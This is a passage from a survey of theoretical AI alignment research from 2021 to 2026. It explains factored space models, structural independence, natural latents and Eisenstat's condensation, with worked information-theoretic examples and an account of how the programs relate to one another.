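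Credal sets are the only one of Dalrymple's three borrowings that is still recognisable. Ammann asks for a framework that can accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and for methods that extend from probabilistic models to "imprecise probabilistic models". The example of a specification is still a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. Critch's boundaries and Wentworth's natural abstractions don't appear, and the further reading doesn't include infra-Bayesianism.

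ARIA's *Funded projects* similarly includes "imprecise probability", one of the older names davidad listed in his 2022 footnote, among the theory teams' areas of expertise. The teams include Ohad Kammar's at the University of Edinburgh, which works on the programme's core mathematical representation, and Fabio Zanasi's at University College London, which works on diagrams for probabilistic processes.

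Dalrymple had planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work. There is less sign that the programs he drew on have used results from ARIA. Ammann reports no answer to his question about unifying the two monads, and Kosoy's recent regret bounds rely on learning theory and optimisation rather than on anything from ARIA. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post complained that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, when small prototypes could have tested the main doubts sooner. The foundations might still be useful to Kosoy and Appel, because a theorem about chaining credal sets would apply to the simplest infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

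## Factored space models and natural abstractions, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple hoped that natural abstractions would make a safety specification short enough for people to trust. Such a specification has to mention large-scale things like people and power stations, which are functions of small-scale details that the world model may also contain. Causal graphs handle such functions badly. In December 2024, *Factored space models*, by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, proposed an alternative that grew out of finite factored sets. Matthias Mayer had been extending Garrabrant's theory since 2023. Their co-authors were Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat, Holger Dell and Magdalena Wache, who had written an illustrated introduction to factored sets.

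The paper gives the example of an image, where the data are pixels but the causes we care about are the positions of objects. Each position is a function of the pixels. A causal graph works well when somebody has already chosen variables at a single level of detail, but it works poorly when it has to contain both the pixels and the objects.

### Why causal graphs fail for summaries

A small example shows the problem. Let $B_1$, $B_2$ and $N$ be independent fair bits, and define

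$$X = (B_1, B_2), \qquad Y = B_1 + B_2, \qquad Z = Y + N.$$

$X$ is the detailed state, $Y$ is a summary of it, and $Z$ is a noisy reading of the summary. $X$ and $Z$ share 0.81 bits of information.

To infer a causal graph from data, we normally want it to meet two conditions. Under the *Markov condition*, every independence that the graph implies must hold in the data. Under *faithfulness*, the graph must imply every independence that holds in the data. No graph of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ meets both:

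1. $Y$ screens off $X$ from $Z$, because $Z$ depends only on the sum and the noise. In a faithful graph, there is therefore no arrow between $X$ and $Z$.
2. $X$ also screens off $Y$ from $Z$. Once we know both bits, we know their sum, so learning $Y$ gives no further help in guessing $Z$. There is therefore no arrow between $Y$ and $Z$ either.
3. $Z$ now has no arrows at all, so by the Markov condition it is independent of $X$. But they share 0.81 bits.

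We could keep the obvious graph $X \to Y \to Z$ and give up faithfulness. The graph would then be true but incomplete, since it doesn't imply the second independence. The methods that infer graphs from data would also lose an assumption they rely on.

The same argument applies to any exact summary in Wentworth's sense. If $Y$ is a function of $X$ and keeps everything that $X$ reveals about some distant $Z$, both independences hold. Any causal graph that contains a system, its natural abstraction and the distant thing the abstraction predicts therefore violates one of the two conditions, unless the system reveals nothing about the distant thing.

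### The model and its theorem

A *factored space* is a product of sets,

$$\Omega = \prod_{i \in I} \Omega_i,$$

and each $\Omega_i$ is a factor. A distribution *factorizes* over the space if it makes the factors independent. The variables we care about are functions on $\Omega$, and nothing prevents one of them from being a function of another. In the example, the factors are $B_1$, $B_2$ and $N$, and we compute $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from them.

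Histories are defined as in 2021. Once we know that an event $C$ has occurred, a history must still *split $C$ cleanly*, so that combining its factors' values from one element of $C$ with the remaining values from another gives an element of $C$. *Structural independence* is the new name for orthogonality, in which histories share no factor. The histories in the example are:

| What we know | History of $X$ | History of $Z$ |
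|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\{B_1, B_2\}$ | $\{B_1, B_2, N\}$ |
| $Y = 0$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{N\}$ |
| $Y = 1$ | $\{B_1, B_2\}$ | $\{N\}$ |
| $Y = 2$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{N\}$ |

If the sum is 0 or 2, we know both bits, so $X$ is constant and its history is empty. If the sum is 1, the bits are either 01 or 10. The first bit then determines $X$, but the history can't be $\{B_1\}$ alone, because the two bits can't vary independently within the event. Combining the first bit of 01 with the second bit of 10, for example, gives 00, which has the wrong sum. The history is therefore $\{B_1, B_2\}$. In all three cases $Z$ is a known number plus $N$, so its history is $\{N\}$. The histories of $X$ and $Z$ never overlap, so $X$ and $Z$ are structurally independent given $Y$.

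The model also represents the second independence. Given $X$, the sum is constant and has an empty history, so it is structurally independent of $Z$. The model therefore represents both facts, which no faithful graph could do.

The main theorem says that, for any variables $U$, $V$ and $W$ on a finite factored space,

$$U \perp V \mid W \iff U \text{ and } V \text{ are independent given } W \text{ in every } P \text{ that factorizes over } \Omega.$$

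One direction is easy to prove. Suppose we learn that $W = w$. This event splits into one condition on the factors in the history of $U$ and a separate condition on the other factors, so the two groups remain independent. $U$ depends only on the first group, and $V$ depends only on the second because its history doesn't overlap with that of $U$. So $U$ and $V$ are independent given $W = w$.

The other direction is harder, because whenever two variables' histories overlap, we have to find a factorizing distribution in which the variables are dependent. The distribution that generated the data may not work, because the variables can be independent in it by coincidence.

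### What was new since 2021

Garrabrant had already proved this equivalence for finite factored sets and called it the fundamental theorem. The newer version replaces the set with a product space and the partitions with functions on that space, which is how probability theorists usually write random variables. According to LessWrong's list of posts on factored sets, Mayer published a reformulation of the theory in July 2023, sixteen months before the joint paper.

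The link to causal graphs also became more definite. Pearl's theory reads independences off a graph using *d-separation*, which checks whether every path between two nodes is blocked. In 2021 Garrabrant described conditional orthogonality as the analogue of d-separation. The 2024 paper goes further and presents the new theorem as a generalisation of the classical result that two variables are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph.

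The classical result is a special case of the new one, as we can show by converting a graph into a factored space. For each node, we create one factor for every combination of its parents' values, so a node with two yes-or-no parents gets four factors. Each factor's value is what the node would be if its parents had those values, as in the earlier example of rain and the wet sidewalk. Choosing probabilities for these factors is the same as choosing the node's conditional probabilities, so the factorizing distributions on the space produce exactly the distributions that fit the graph. Two nodes are therefore independent in every factorizing distribution if and only if they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. This means that structural independence and d-separation agree on every graph.

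This translation theorem connects factored spaces to Pearl's theory rather than to another alignment program. It works in only one direction, because some factored spaces have no equivalent graph. The example with the sum has a factored space model, but no graph meets both conditions.

Structural independence also has a property that slides from a talk by Garrabrant list as *composition*: if $U$ is orthogonal to $V$ and to $W$ separately, it is orthogonal to the pair. Ordinary independence doesn't have this property. When all four cards are equally likely, outer-or-inner is independent of size and independent of parity, but size and parity together determine it. Outer-or-inner is not orthogonal to either one, because its history contains both factors.

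### Infinite spaces

The 2021 theory had trouble with infinite sets, because the question of whether an infinite sequence of coin flips has only finitely many heads seemed to have an empty history. In *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), Alex Appel, one of the founders of infra-Bayesianism, moved the theory to compact metrizable spaces, a well-behaved kind of infinite space. Appel also allowed only partitions whose parts can be topologically separated from one another. This excludes the coin-flip question, because any finite run of flips is compatible with either answer. The post builds directly on Garrabrant's definitions and extends factored sets, but it does not change infra-Bayesianism.

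Mayer took longer to reach a different solution. He posted a counterexample for measurable spaces in October 2023, a well-defined version of history three days later, and the fundamental theorem for such spaces in November. His more general treatment, *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024), appeared in the same month as the joint paper. It starts from any independent family of random elements on a probability space and characterises every independence that follows from the family's independence. To do this, it uses sets of factors that can vary with the outcome. In the table, for example, the history of $X$ is empty for some values of $Y$ and contains two factors for another.

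Mayer considers only distributions that assign probability 0 to every event that had probability 0 originally. With fair coins, the probability of only finitely many heads is 0, so it is 0 in all these distributions. An event with probability 0 is independent of everything, including itself. The empty history is therefore correct, and Mayer doesn't need to exclude the question.

Mayer also restates Garrabrant's argument about the noisy line in terms of Pearl's *structural causal models*, which compute each variable from other variables and independent noise. In a forum comment, he explains that the first variable is an ancestor of the second in every such model where the relevant independence is structural rather than a numerical coincidence. Researchers who prefer these models can therefore use the conclusion without adopting factored sets.

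Garrabrant had left open whether an algorithm could always decide if a given order in time follows from a list of orthogonality facts. Mayer said in another comment that he was writing up a result on this question for the finite case, but none of the five posts listed on his forum page is about it.

### The sum as a natural abstraction

Natural abstractions offer a second way to describe the variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. In that program, a summary of $X$ is good enough for $Z$ if it leads to the same predictions:

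| $X$ | $Y$ | Prediction for $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| 11 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely |

Two states of $X$ lead to the same prediction exactly when they have the same sum. $Y$ is therefore the smallest summary of $X$ that keeps everything relevant to $Z$, by Wentworth's Minimal Map Theorem. $Y$ has 1.5 bits of entropy, compared with 2 for $X$.

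The theorem about factored spaces gives a general link in one direction. If some function $f(X)$ structurally screens off $X$ from $Z$, then

$$P(Z \mid X) = P(Z \mid f(X))$$

in every distribution that factorizes. Anyone who finds such a function has a summary in Wentworth's sense, and it remains a summary if the bits or the noise become biased. It need not be the smallest one, since $X$ trivially screens off itself. We have to ask for the coarsest function that works, which in this case is $Y$.

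Even the coarsest such function may keep more than Wentworth's summary does. Suppose the distant observer learns only whether $Z$ is even or odd. Because $N$ is a fair bit, both are equally likely whatever $X$ is, so the smallest summary for this observer is empty. But the parity of $Z$ still depends structurally on all three factors. If $N$ were 1 only 10% of the time, the parity of $Z$ would match the parity of $Y$ in 90% of cases. The coarsest structural summary is therefore the parity of $Y$. The summaries differ because Wentworth's definition uses only the actual probabilities, whereas structural independence must hold for every choice of the factors' probabilities.

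Small errors are a more serious obstacle to combining the programs. If the reading $Z$ also displays the first bit one time in a million, the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ is less than a millionth of a bit, and $Y$ is still an excellent summary by the standards of natural abstractions. But the history of $Z$ given $Y = 1$ includes both bits, so structural independence fails completely. Real summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, nearly always leave a small dependence of this kind, so a useful translation theorem would need an approximate version of structural independence.

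$Y$ also fails to meet the definition that Wentworth adopted later. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent variables are functions of another's, and they need a summary that can be recovered from each part of the system separately. $Y$ cannot be recovered from $Z$ alone, because when $Z$ is 1, there is a one-third chance that the sum is 0 and a two-thirds chance that it is 1. If the noise were 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, the remainder of $Z$ after division by 3 would equal the sum, and $Y$ would qualify.

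Factored space models don't determine which variables to start from, either. For the two correlated particles in the 2023 review of natural abstractions, which Lang co-wrote, a model could use the center of mass and the separation as factors, because they are independent. But if the positions are normally distributed, infinitely many other pairs of combinations of them are also independent, so, as with fair bits, the data fit all of these factorizations equally well.

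### The reference list and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on factored spaces cites Richens and Everitt's theorem on agents that adapt to change, as well as "Discovering Agents", a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind on identifying agents through causal experiments. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on structural independence doesn't depend on either work. None of their paper's 27 references concerns natural abstractions, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism or boundaries.

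Lang and Garrabrant knew the omitted work. Lang had spent part of 2023 checking Wentworth's proofs, and Garrabrant had invented Cartesian frames and debated boundaries with Critch. The paper is written for researchers who use causal graphs, and its proofs don't depend on that work. Its subject still overlaps heavily with Wentworth's, since both concern large-scale variables that are functions of small-scale ones. In April 2026 the IT University of Copenhagen's research database still listed the paper as a preprint.

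Mayer's general theory is the only later work that clearly builds on the theorem. Its sections on applications and further work don't discuss natural latents, boundaries or interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks). In forum comments, Mayer argues that we need to find modules and search processes in a network's internal computation to know what an AI system will do before we run it, but he doesn't use structural independence to look for them.

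The only posts on LessWrong's list from after December 2024 are Mayer's July 2025 announcement of his paper and a short post called *Pythia*. The list also includes Lakin's May 2023 compilation of material on boundaries. No one has yet published a construction that expresses Critch's boundary in factored spaces, although the newer formalism would make one easier to write down.

Interpretability researchers have meanwhile reached similar questions by other routes. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) studies how to find high-level causal variables in a low-level system such as a neural network. It proves that an existing algorithm recovers a causal model whose variables summarise the system consistently under interventions. These variables are unique, up to trivial changes, if each has some low-level variables that influence only it and some that only it influences. Its definition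 of abstraction comes from earlier academic work by Beckers and Halpern and by Rubenstein and colleagues. One of its tests uses a network that solves arithmetic problems.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is closer in vocabulary to factored space models. It argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, tend to learn factored representations, which divide the world into separate parts, because they learn to predict the next token. Garrabrant's theorem is about which independences follow once the factors are fixed, so it could help describe such a representation but wouldn't explain why a network learns it.

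## Natural latents and condensation, 2023 to 2026

In a factored space model, we start from the factors and work out which variables are independent. With natural latents, which John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed since 2023, we start instead from several observations that depend on one another. We then look for a hidden variable that explains the dependence and that other people modelling the same observations would also find. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, we look for a system of such variables. In March 2026 Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang proved theorems that turn the objects of each theory into objects of the other.

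### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that a model includes to explain observations. For example, a model of repeated coin flips may include the coin's bias. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the observations and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent*, with error at most $\varepsilon$ bits, if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* requires the observations to be nearly independent once we know $\Lambda$:

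$$\sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon.$$

With two observations, the left-hand side is the conditional mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.

*Redundancy* requires each observation on its own to nearly determine $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of well-separated chunks. We can estimate the temperature from any one chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of another.

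The redundancy condition above is the *strong* version. *Weak* redundancy requires only that we can recover $\Lambda$ after leaving out any one observation:

$$H(\Lambda \mid \text{all observations except } X_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

When there are only two observations, the two versions are the same. The weak version came first. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* illustrates it with a biased die, where 999 rolls give almost as much information about the bias as 1,000. A single roll gives very little, so the bias isn't redundant in the strong sense. Wentworth and Lorell get around this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. This grouping also improves their error bounds, which get worse as the number of observations grows.

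Many everyday concepts fall between strong and weak redundancy. Nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, so strong redundancy is too strict. Weak redundancy is not strict enough, since we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. Wentworth and Lorell considered requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise it. The obvious way of formalising this fails because xor can hide information across several variables, as in the three bits discussed below.

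Another difficulty is that no finite number of flips determines a coin's bias exactly. The early posts therefore allowed latents that the observations determine only up to some randomness, as long as each part of the data gives the same information about them. *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* shows that if a latent of this looser kind exists, so does one that the observations approximately determine. The researchers found the key formula when they set one error to zero, which they wrongly believed they had already proved they could do.

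### Why two agents' latents must agree

The 2025 paper's central theorem concerns two latents over the same observations. Suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy. Then $\Lambda$ nearly determines $\Lambda'$. For two observations,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. Suppose we know $\Lambda$ but are still uncertain about $\Lambda'$. Either observation would determine $\Lambda'$, apart from small errors, so the observations must still share at least as much information as we are missing about $\Lambda'$, again apart from small errors. But mediation means they share almost no information once we know $\Lambda$, so we can't have been very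 uncertain about $\Lambda'$.

In their worked example, Carol initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely, then flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let $\Lambda'$ be whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so by the inequality, the bias determines $\Lambda'$ to within 0.058 bits.

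If both latents are natural, the theorem applies in both directions, which gives uniqueness. With two observations, each latent has at most $3\varepsilon$ bits of entropy given the other. If the errors are zero, the latents are the same variable with different labels.

The paper applies this to translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that makes the observations independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If it is, the guarantee follows from the theorem above. Conversely, Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since the observations are independent once we know one of them. A latent that is a function of Bob's in both cases must be a function of each observation, which is the redundancy condition.

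With more than two observations, the same argument gives weak redundancy. Bob could use all but one of the observations as his latent, and the observations would still be independent given it. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from any such set, but not necessarily from a single observation.

Even with this guarantee, Alice's latent may be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice, so Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encoding still applies. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that agents must still work out which words refer to which latents in order to communicate.

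The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already identified a weakness in the theory when their predictions differ even slightly. Suppose Alice is certain that two screens will stay blank. Bob expects the same, but gives a one-in-a-million chance that both will show the same random string of ten million bits. Their predictions are almost identical, but what the screens show is a natural latent for Bob with about 10 bits of entropy, whereas Alice's only natural latent is a constant.

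### What remains of the telephone theorem

A natural latent doesn't always exist. If $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent over two observations, we can calculate it from either one, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) = \Lambda.$$

Wentworth called this a deterministic constraint in the telephone theorem. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observations are independent given the value of such a constraint.

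The earlier chain of players, who pass on one bit perfectly and flip a second bit one time in ten, shows the connection. Take the original message and the message after ten steps as the two observations. Both contain the first bit, so its redundancy error is zero. Given the first bit, the messages share only 0.008 bits of information, all about the second bit, so the mediation error is 0.008. After five steps it is 0.08. The first bit is therefore a good natural latent after ten steps, without taking a limit. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a Markov chain in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest is thoroughly mixed.

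Natural latents keep the idea of a conserved quantity, but their theorems don't depend on the telephone theorem or the proof that Chan, Lang and Jenner repaired. They also don't restrict the size of the summary.

It is still unclear when to expect natural latents. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post on the mathematics considered it an open question which environments and agents give rise to many of them, and hoped for a theorem that a bounded agent, given enough observations and computing power, will learn a model whose parts correspond to parts of the real system. Such a theorem would connect natural abstractions to selection theorems, which Wentworth has wanted since 2021.

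### Condensation

In *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, Eisenstat asks how to organise information so that we can answer any set of questions by reading as little as possible. Ordinary compression is designed to make a whole file as short as possible, but we may then have to unpack all of it to answer one question.

In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Abram Demski (2025) compares this to an information desk with notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the fetched pile small. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the equations are best kept in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk carries the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

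In the theory's probabilistic version, the questions are variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latent variables. For each non-empty set $A$ of questions there is a latent $Y_A$, which *serves* the questions in $A$, though most of these latents may be constant and so contain nothing. The latents that serve a question must together determine its answer. For a set $Q$ of questions, the *conditioned score* is

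$$\operatorname{score}(Q) = \sum_{A \cap Q \neq \varnothing} H(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A}),$$

where $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ is all the latents that serve strictly larger sets containing $A$. The score counts only what $Y_A$ adds to these broader latents, because the clerk always fetches them along with it. The score can never be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every $Q$, the latents are a *perfect condensation*.

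Suppose there are two observations, each consisting of a fair bit that they share and a private fair bit of noise. We can store the shared bit once and tag it with both observations, or store each observation separately:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Score with a shared latent | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Second observation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
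| Both | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

The version with a shared latent is a perfect condensation. The shared bit is also an exact natural latent, because we can read it from either observation and, once we know it, only independent noise remains. Condensation also gives the noise bits their own latents. Demski thinks Wentworth's theory leaves these out, because a natural latent is information that appears in more than one place.

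Eisenstat proves that a system of latents is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Any single observation that a latent serves is enough to determine that latent.
- Once we know all the latents that serve strictly larger sets containing $A$, $Y_A$ is independent of every other latent except those that serve subsets of $A$.

The first condition is strong redundancy, applied separately to each latent and only to the observations it serves.

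Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must nearly match, a result he calls the agreement theorem and also the objectivity theorem. Let $Y_{\supseteq A}$ be the bundle of all latents that serve every question in $A$, and possibly others. For any two perfect condensations and the same $A$, each condensation's bundle determines the other's.

The individual latents can differ. Suppose three observations all share a fair bit $T$, the first two also share a fair bit $P$, and each has private noise. One person might use $P$ as the latent for the first two observations, while another uses $P$ xor $T$. $P$ and $P$ xor $T$ are independent, but anyone who knows $T$ can convert one into the other. The bundle $\{T, P\}$ therefore contains the same information as $\{T, P \text{ xor } T\}$.

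We can derive the theorem for a pair of observations from the inequality used for natural latents. In the first person's condensation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine the bundle for that pair. In the second person's, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the corresponding bundle. The second bundle therefore determines the first, and we can swap the two people to prove the converse. For larger sets, we add one observation at a time and repeat the argument. Eisenstat also has a version for imperfect scores, where some information may have leaked into neighboring latents. We may then need a slightly larger bundle from one condensation to recover a latent of the other.

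### Translating one theory into the other

Eisenstat says only that the paper's motivation resembles that of natural latents. Gillen and Chiang wrote that nobody had yet worked out the mathematical relationship. They worked it out during a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support theoretical work on alignment, and published their results on 4 March 2026.

One of their theorems turns a natural latent into a condensation. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with strong redundancy and an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\Lambda$ serve all the observations, let each $X_i$ be its own private latent, and leave the other latents empty. For any set $Q$ of questions,

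$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{score}(Q) &= H(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in Q} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) \\
&\le H(\Lambda) + H(X_Q \mid \Lambda) + \varepsilon \\
&= H(X_Q) + H(\Lambda \mid X_Q) + \varepsilon \\
&\le H(X_Q) + 2\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses mediation, the third follows from writing the joint entropy of $X_Q$ and $\Lambda$ in two ways, and the last uses strong redundancy. The score is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible for every set of questions, so the error at most doubles.

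Suppose the second observation's copy of the shared bit is wrong one time in a hundred. If we use the first observation's copy as $\Lambda$, the mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.08 bits. Answering the question about the second observation then takes 2.08 bits when 2 would be enough. The scores for the other questions are perfect, so the error is half what the theorem allows.

In the other direction, suppose every score in a condensation is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Gillen and Chiang choose any group of two or more observations and bundle together all the latents that serve at least two of them. This bundle is a *weak* natural latent over the group:

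- Mediation holds because only latents that serve a single member of the group are left out, and in a good condensation these are nearly independent of one another given the bundle.
- Weak redundancy holds because every latent in the bundle still serves at least one observation after we drop any one of them. When the scores are good, a set of observations nearly determines all the latents that serve any of them.

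Obtaining a strong natural latent requires an extra condition: almost everything that some members of the group share must be shared by all of them. The example with $T$ and $P$ violates this. The bundle $\{T, P\}$ is a weak natural latent because any two of the three observations determine both bits, but it isn't a strong one because the third observation contains no information about $P$. $T$ alone isn't a strong natural latent either, since the first two observations would still share $P$. But the same condensation gives a strong natural latent for each pair of observations, with $T$ and $P$ together for the first two and just $T$ for either of the other pairs.

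Gillen and Chiang also show that uniqueness for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Their proof converts two natural latents over the same observations into two perfect condensations. Each natural latent serves every observation, and no latent serves a larger set, so each bundle contains only the natural latent. Eisenstat's theorem says that the two bundles determine each other, so the two natural latents do too.

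These theorems let us translate between the two theories, under stated conditions and with stated errors, but they don't make the theories equivalent. If we convert a natural latent into a condensation and then bundle the latents that serve at least two observations, we get the original natural latent back. But if we start from the condensation with $T$ and $P$, the weak natural latent merges $T$ and $P$ into one variable, so we can no longer tell that $P$ concerns only the first two observations. Condensation is therefore the more general theory when strong natural latents exist.

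The theorems haven't yet led either program to use the other's results. *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists Gillen and Chiang's post as background reading and acknowledges Gillen's comments, but none of its definitions or arguments depends on the post's translation.

### Three bits with no strong latent

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $X_3$ be $X_1$ xor $X_2$. Any two of these bits are independent, but together they determine the third. All three bits together form a weak natural latent. Mediation holds because nothing is uncertain given the latent, and we can recover the latent after leaving out any one bit.

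No strong natural latent exists. Such a latent would have to be a function of $X_1$ and also of $X_2$, which are independent, so it could only be a constant. A constant leaves the three bits as dependent as before, with a mediation error of 1 bit. Allowing small errors doesn't help much. The inequality from the uniqueness theorem limits how much information an approximately redundant latent can contain here, so at least one error must be 1/7 of a bit or more.

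A perfect condensation is also impossible. It would score 1 bit for $X_1$ alone, 1 bit for $X_2$ alone, and 2 bits for both. Asking the two questions together would save nothing, so no latent that serves both could contain any information. The same is true of the other pairs. Only the private latents would remain, with 1 bit each, so the score for all three questions would be 3 bits. But three bits that satisfy this rule have only 2 bits of entropy. By the same reasoning with errors allowed, some score in any condensation of these variables must be at least a quarter of a bit too high.

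Demski attributes such failures to negative *interaction information*, a measure of what several variables share. If we try to calculate the content of the latent that serves all three questions by adding the single entropies, subtracting those of the pairs and adding back the total, we get

$$(1+1+1) - (2+2+2) + 2 = -1 \text{ bit},$$

and no variable can contain a negative amount of information.

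The example also shows why Gillen and Chiang's conversion into a condensation requires strong redundancy. The last step of their proof has to work when $Q$ is a single question, but one xor bit leaves half of the weak latent unknown.

### Demski's assessment and the choice of variables

Demski had long wanted a general theory of data structures, and he wrote that condensation was the first work he had seen that felt like progress toward one. He suggested applying condensation to the activations of neural networks to find features that people can interpret. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, he emphasized that retrieving a small part of the information is enough to answer typical questions.

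He also has reservations about condensation, which accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. The results assume that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. He finds both assumptions hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible. If visitors asked only one question at a time, we could store each answer separately and would have no reason to look for shared concepts.

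Storing the latents as strings of 0s and 1s creates another problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, one latent would record the 70% and each bit would have its own short latent. Each bit has only 0.88 bits of entropy, but no non-empty string is shorter than one bit, so the total is too long. Eisenstat may have a solution in which the top latent supplies probabilities for the other latents, and the score uses those probabilities instead of the strings' lengths.

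According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to think of concepts as things that agents with enough in common can agree on. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it also gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabeling.

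Both theories still require someone to choose the variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. Eisenstat avoids calling his variables "observable", because dividing our observations into variables already imposes some concepts on them. Garrabrant designed factored sets partly to address this problem, and Eisenstat co-wrote the paper on factored space models. But Gillen and Chiang's theorems take the list of variables as given and don't use factored spaces.

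### Testing and loosening the conditions

Neither theory's definition comes with an efficient method for finding latents. For natural latents, *Calculating natural latents via resampling* gives one whose errors are within a known bound of the best possible, so if its errors are large, we can rule out a much better latent. Its resampling method is related to the one Wentworth used to define redundant information in 2022. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes searching for the latent with the highest sum of mutual information with each observation, which is probably easier than optimising mediation and redundancy directly.

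In *Elementary Condensation*, Jan Kirchner (2026) computed Eisenstat's score for features of small language models. He began with an artificial dataset in which three words share a topic. Each word has two bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for the choice between two words on that topic. If a latent for the topic covers all three words, any two words take 3 bits to describe. If we mistakenly let it cover only the second and third, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and the first two words then take 4 bits. A concept in this theory therefore has to include both the information it contains and which observations it is about.

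He then compared three ways of extracting features from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds many features, only a few of which are active at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing every observation separately. It also beat PCA on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. PCA did better when the model had to remember which of 50 words came first. The autoencoder used its few features for individual words, while PCA used broad distinctions that covered more of the list.

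None of the methods found much shared information in random passages from the web. Kirchner thinks this is because he used positions in the text as the observations, and he says phrases or clauses might work better. He stresses that he has tested the score as a way to compare features but has not tested Eisenstat's agreement theorem. He suggests testing the theorem by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts.

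*Research directions in condensation* loosens the theory by dropping the requirement that a single observation determine each latent that serves it. In an *almost perfect condensation*, any sufficiently large set of the observations that a latent serves must nearly determine that latent. The survey's example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums that involve the same die are enough to estimate its bias closely. This looser condition is close to the one between strong and weak redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell wanted for recognising a dog, although the survey doesn't derive it from their work.

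Agreement still holds under the looser conditions. The latents of two almost perfect condensations correspond one to one if there are few latents, the independence condition approximately holds, and different latents serve sufficiently different sets of observations. Without that last requirement, a few latents of one condensation determine each latent of the other. According to the survey, something similar probably holds for a random walk. We can summarise the walk by recording its position halfway, then halfway through each part, and so on. If a second summary divides the walk at different points, no position in one summary exactly matches a position in the other, but we can estimate each position well from a few nearby positions in the other summary.

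The looser definition is also no longer clearly connected to the score. With a threshold of two observations, the three xor bits qualify with one latent that contains all of them. To answer a question about one bit, we would then have to read two bits of information, twice as much as necessary. The survey leaves open how to reconcile almost perfect condensation with reading as little as possible.

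## What the reference lists show, 2021 to 2026

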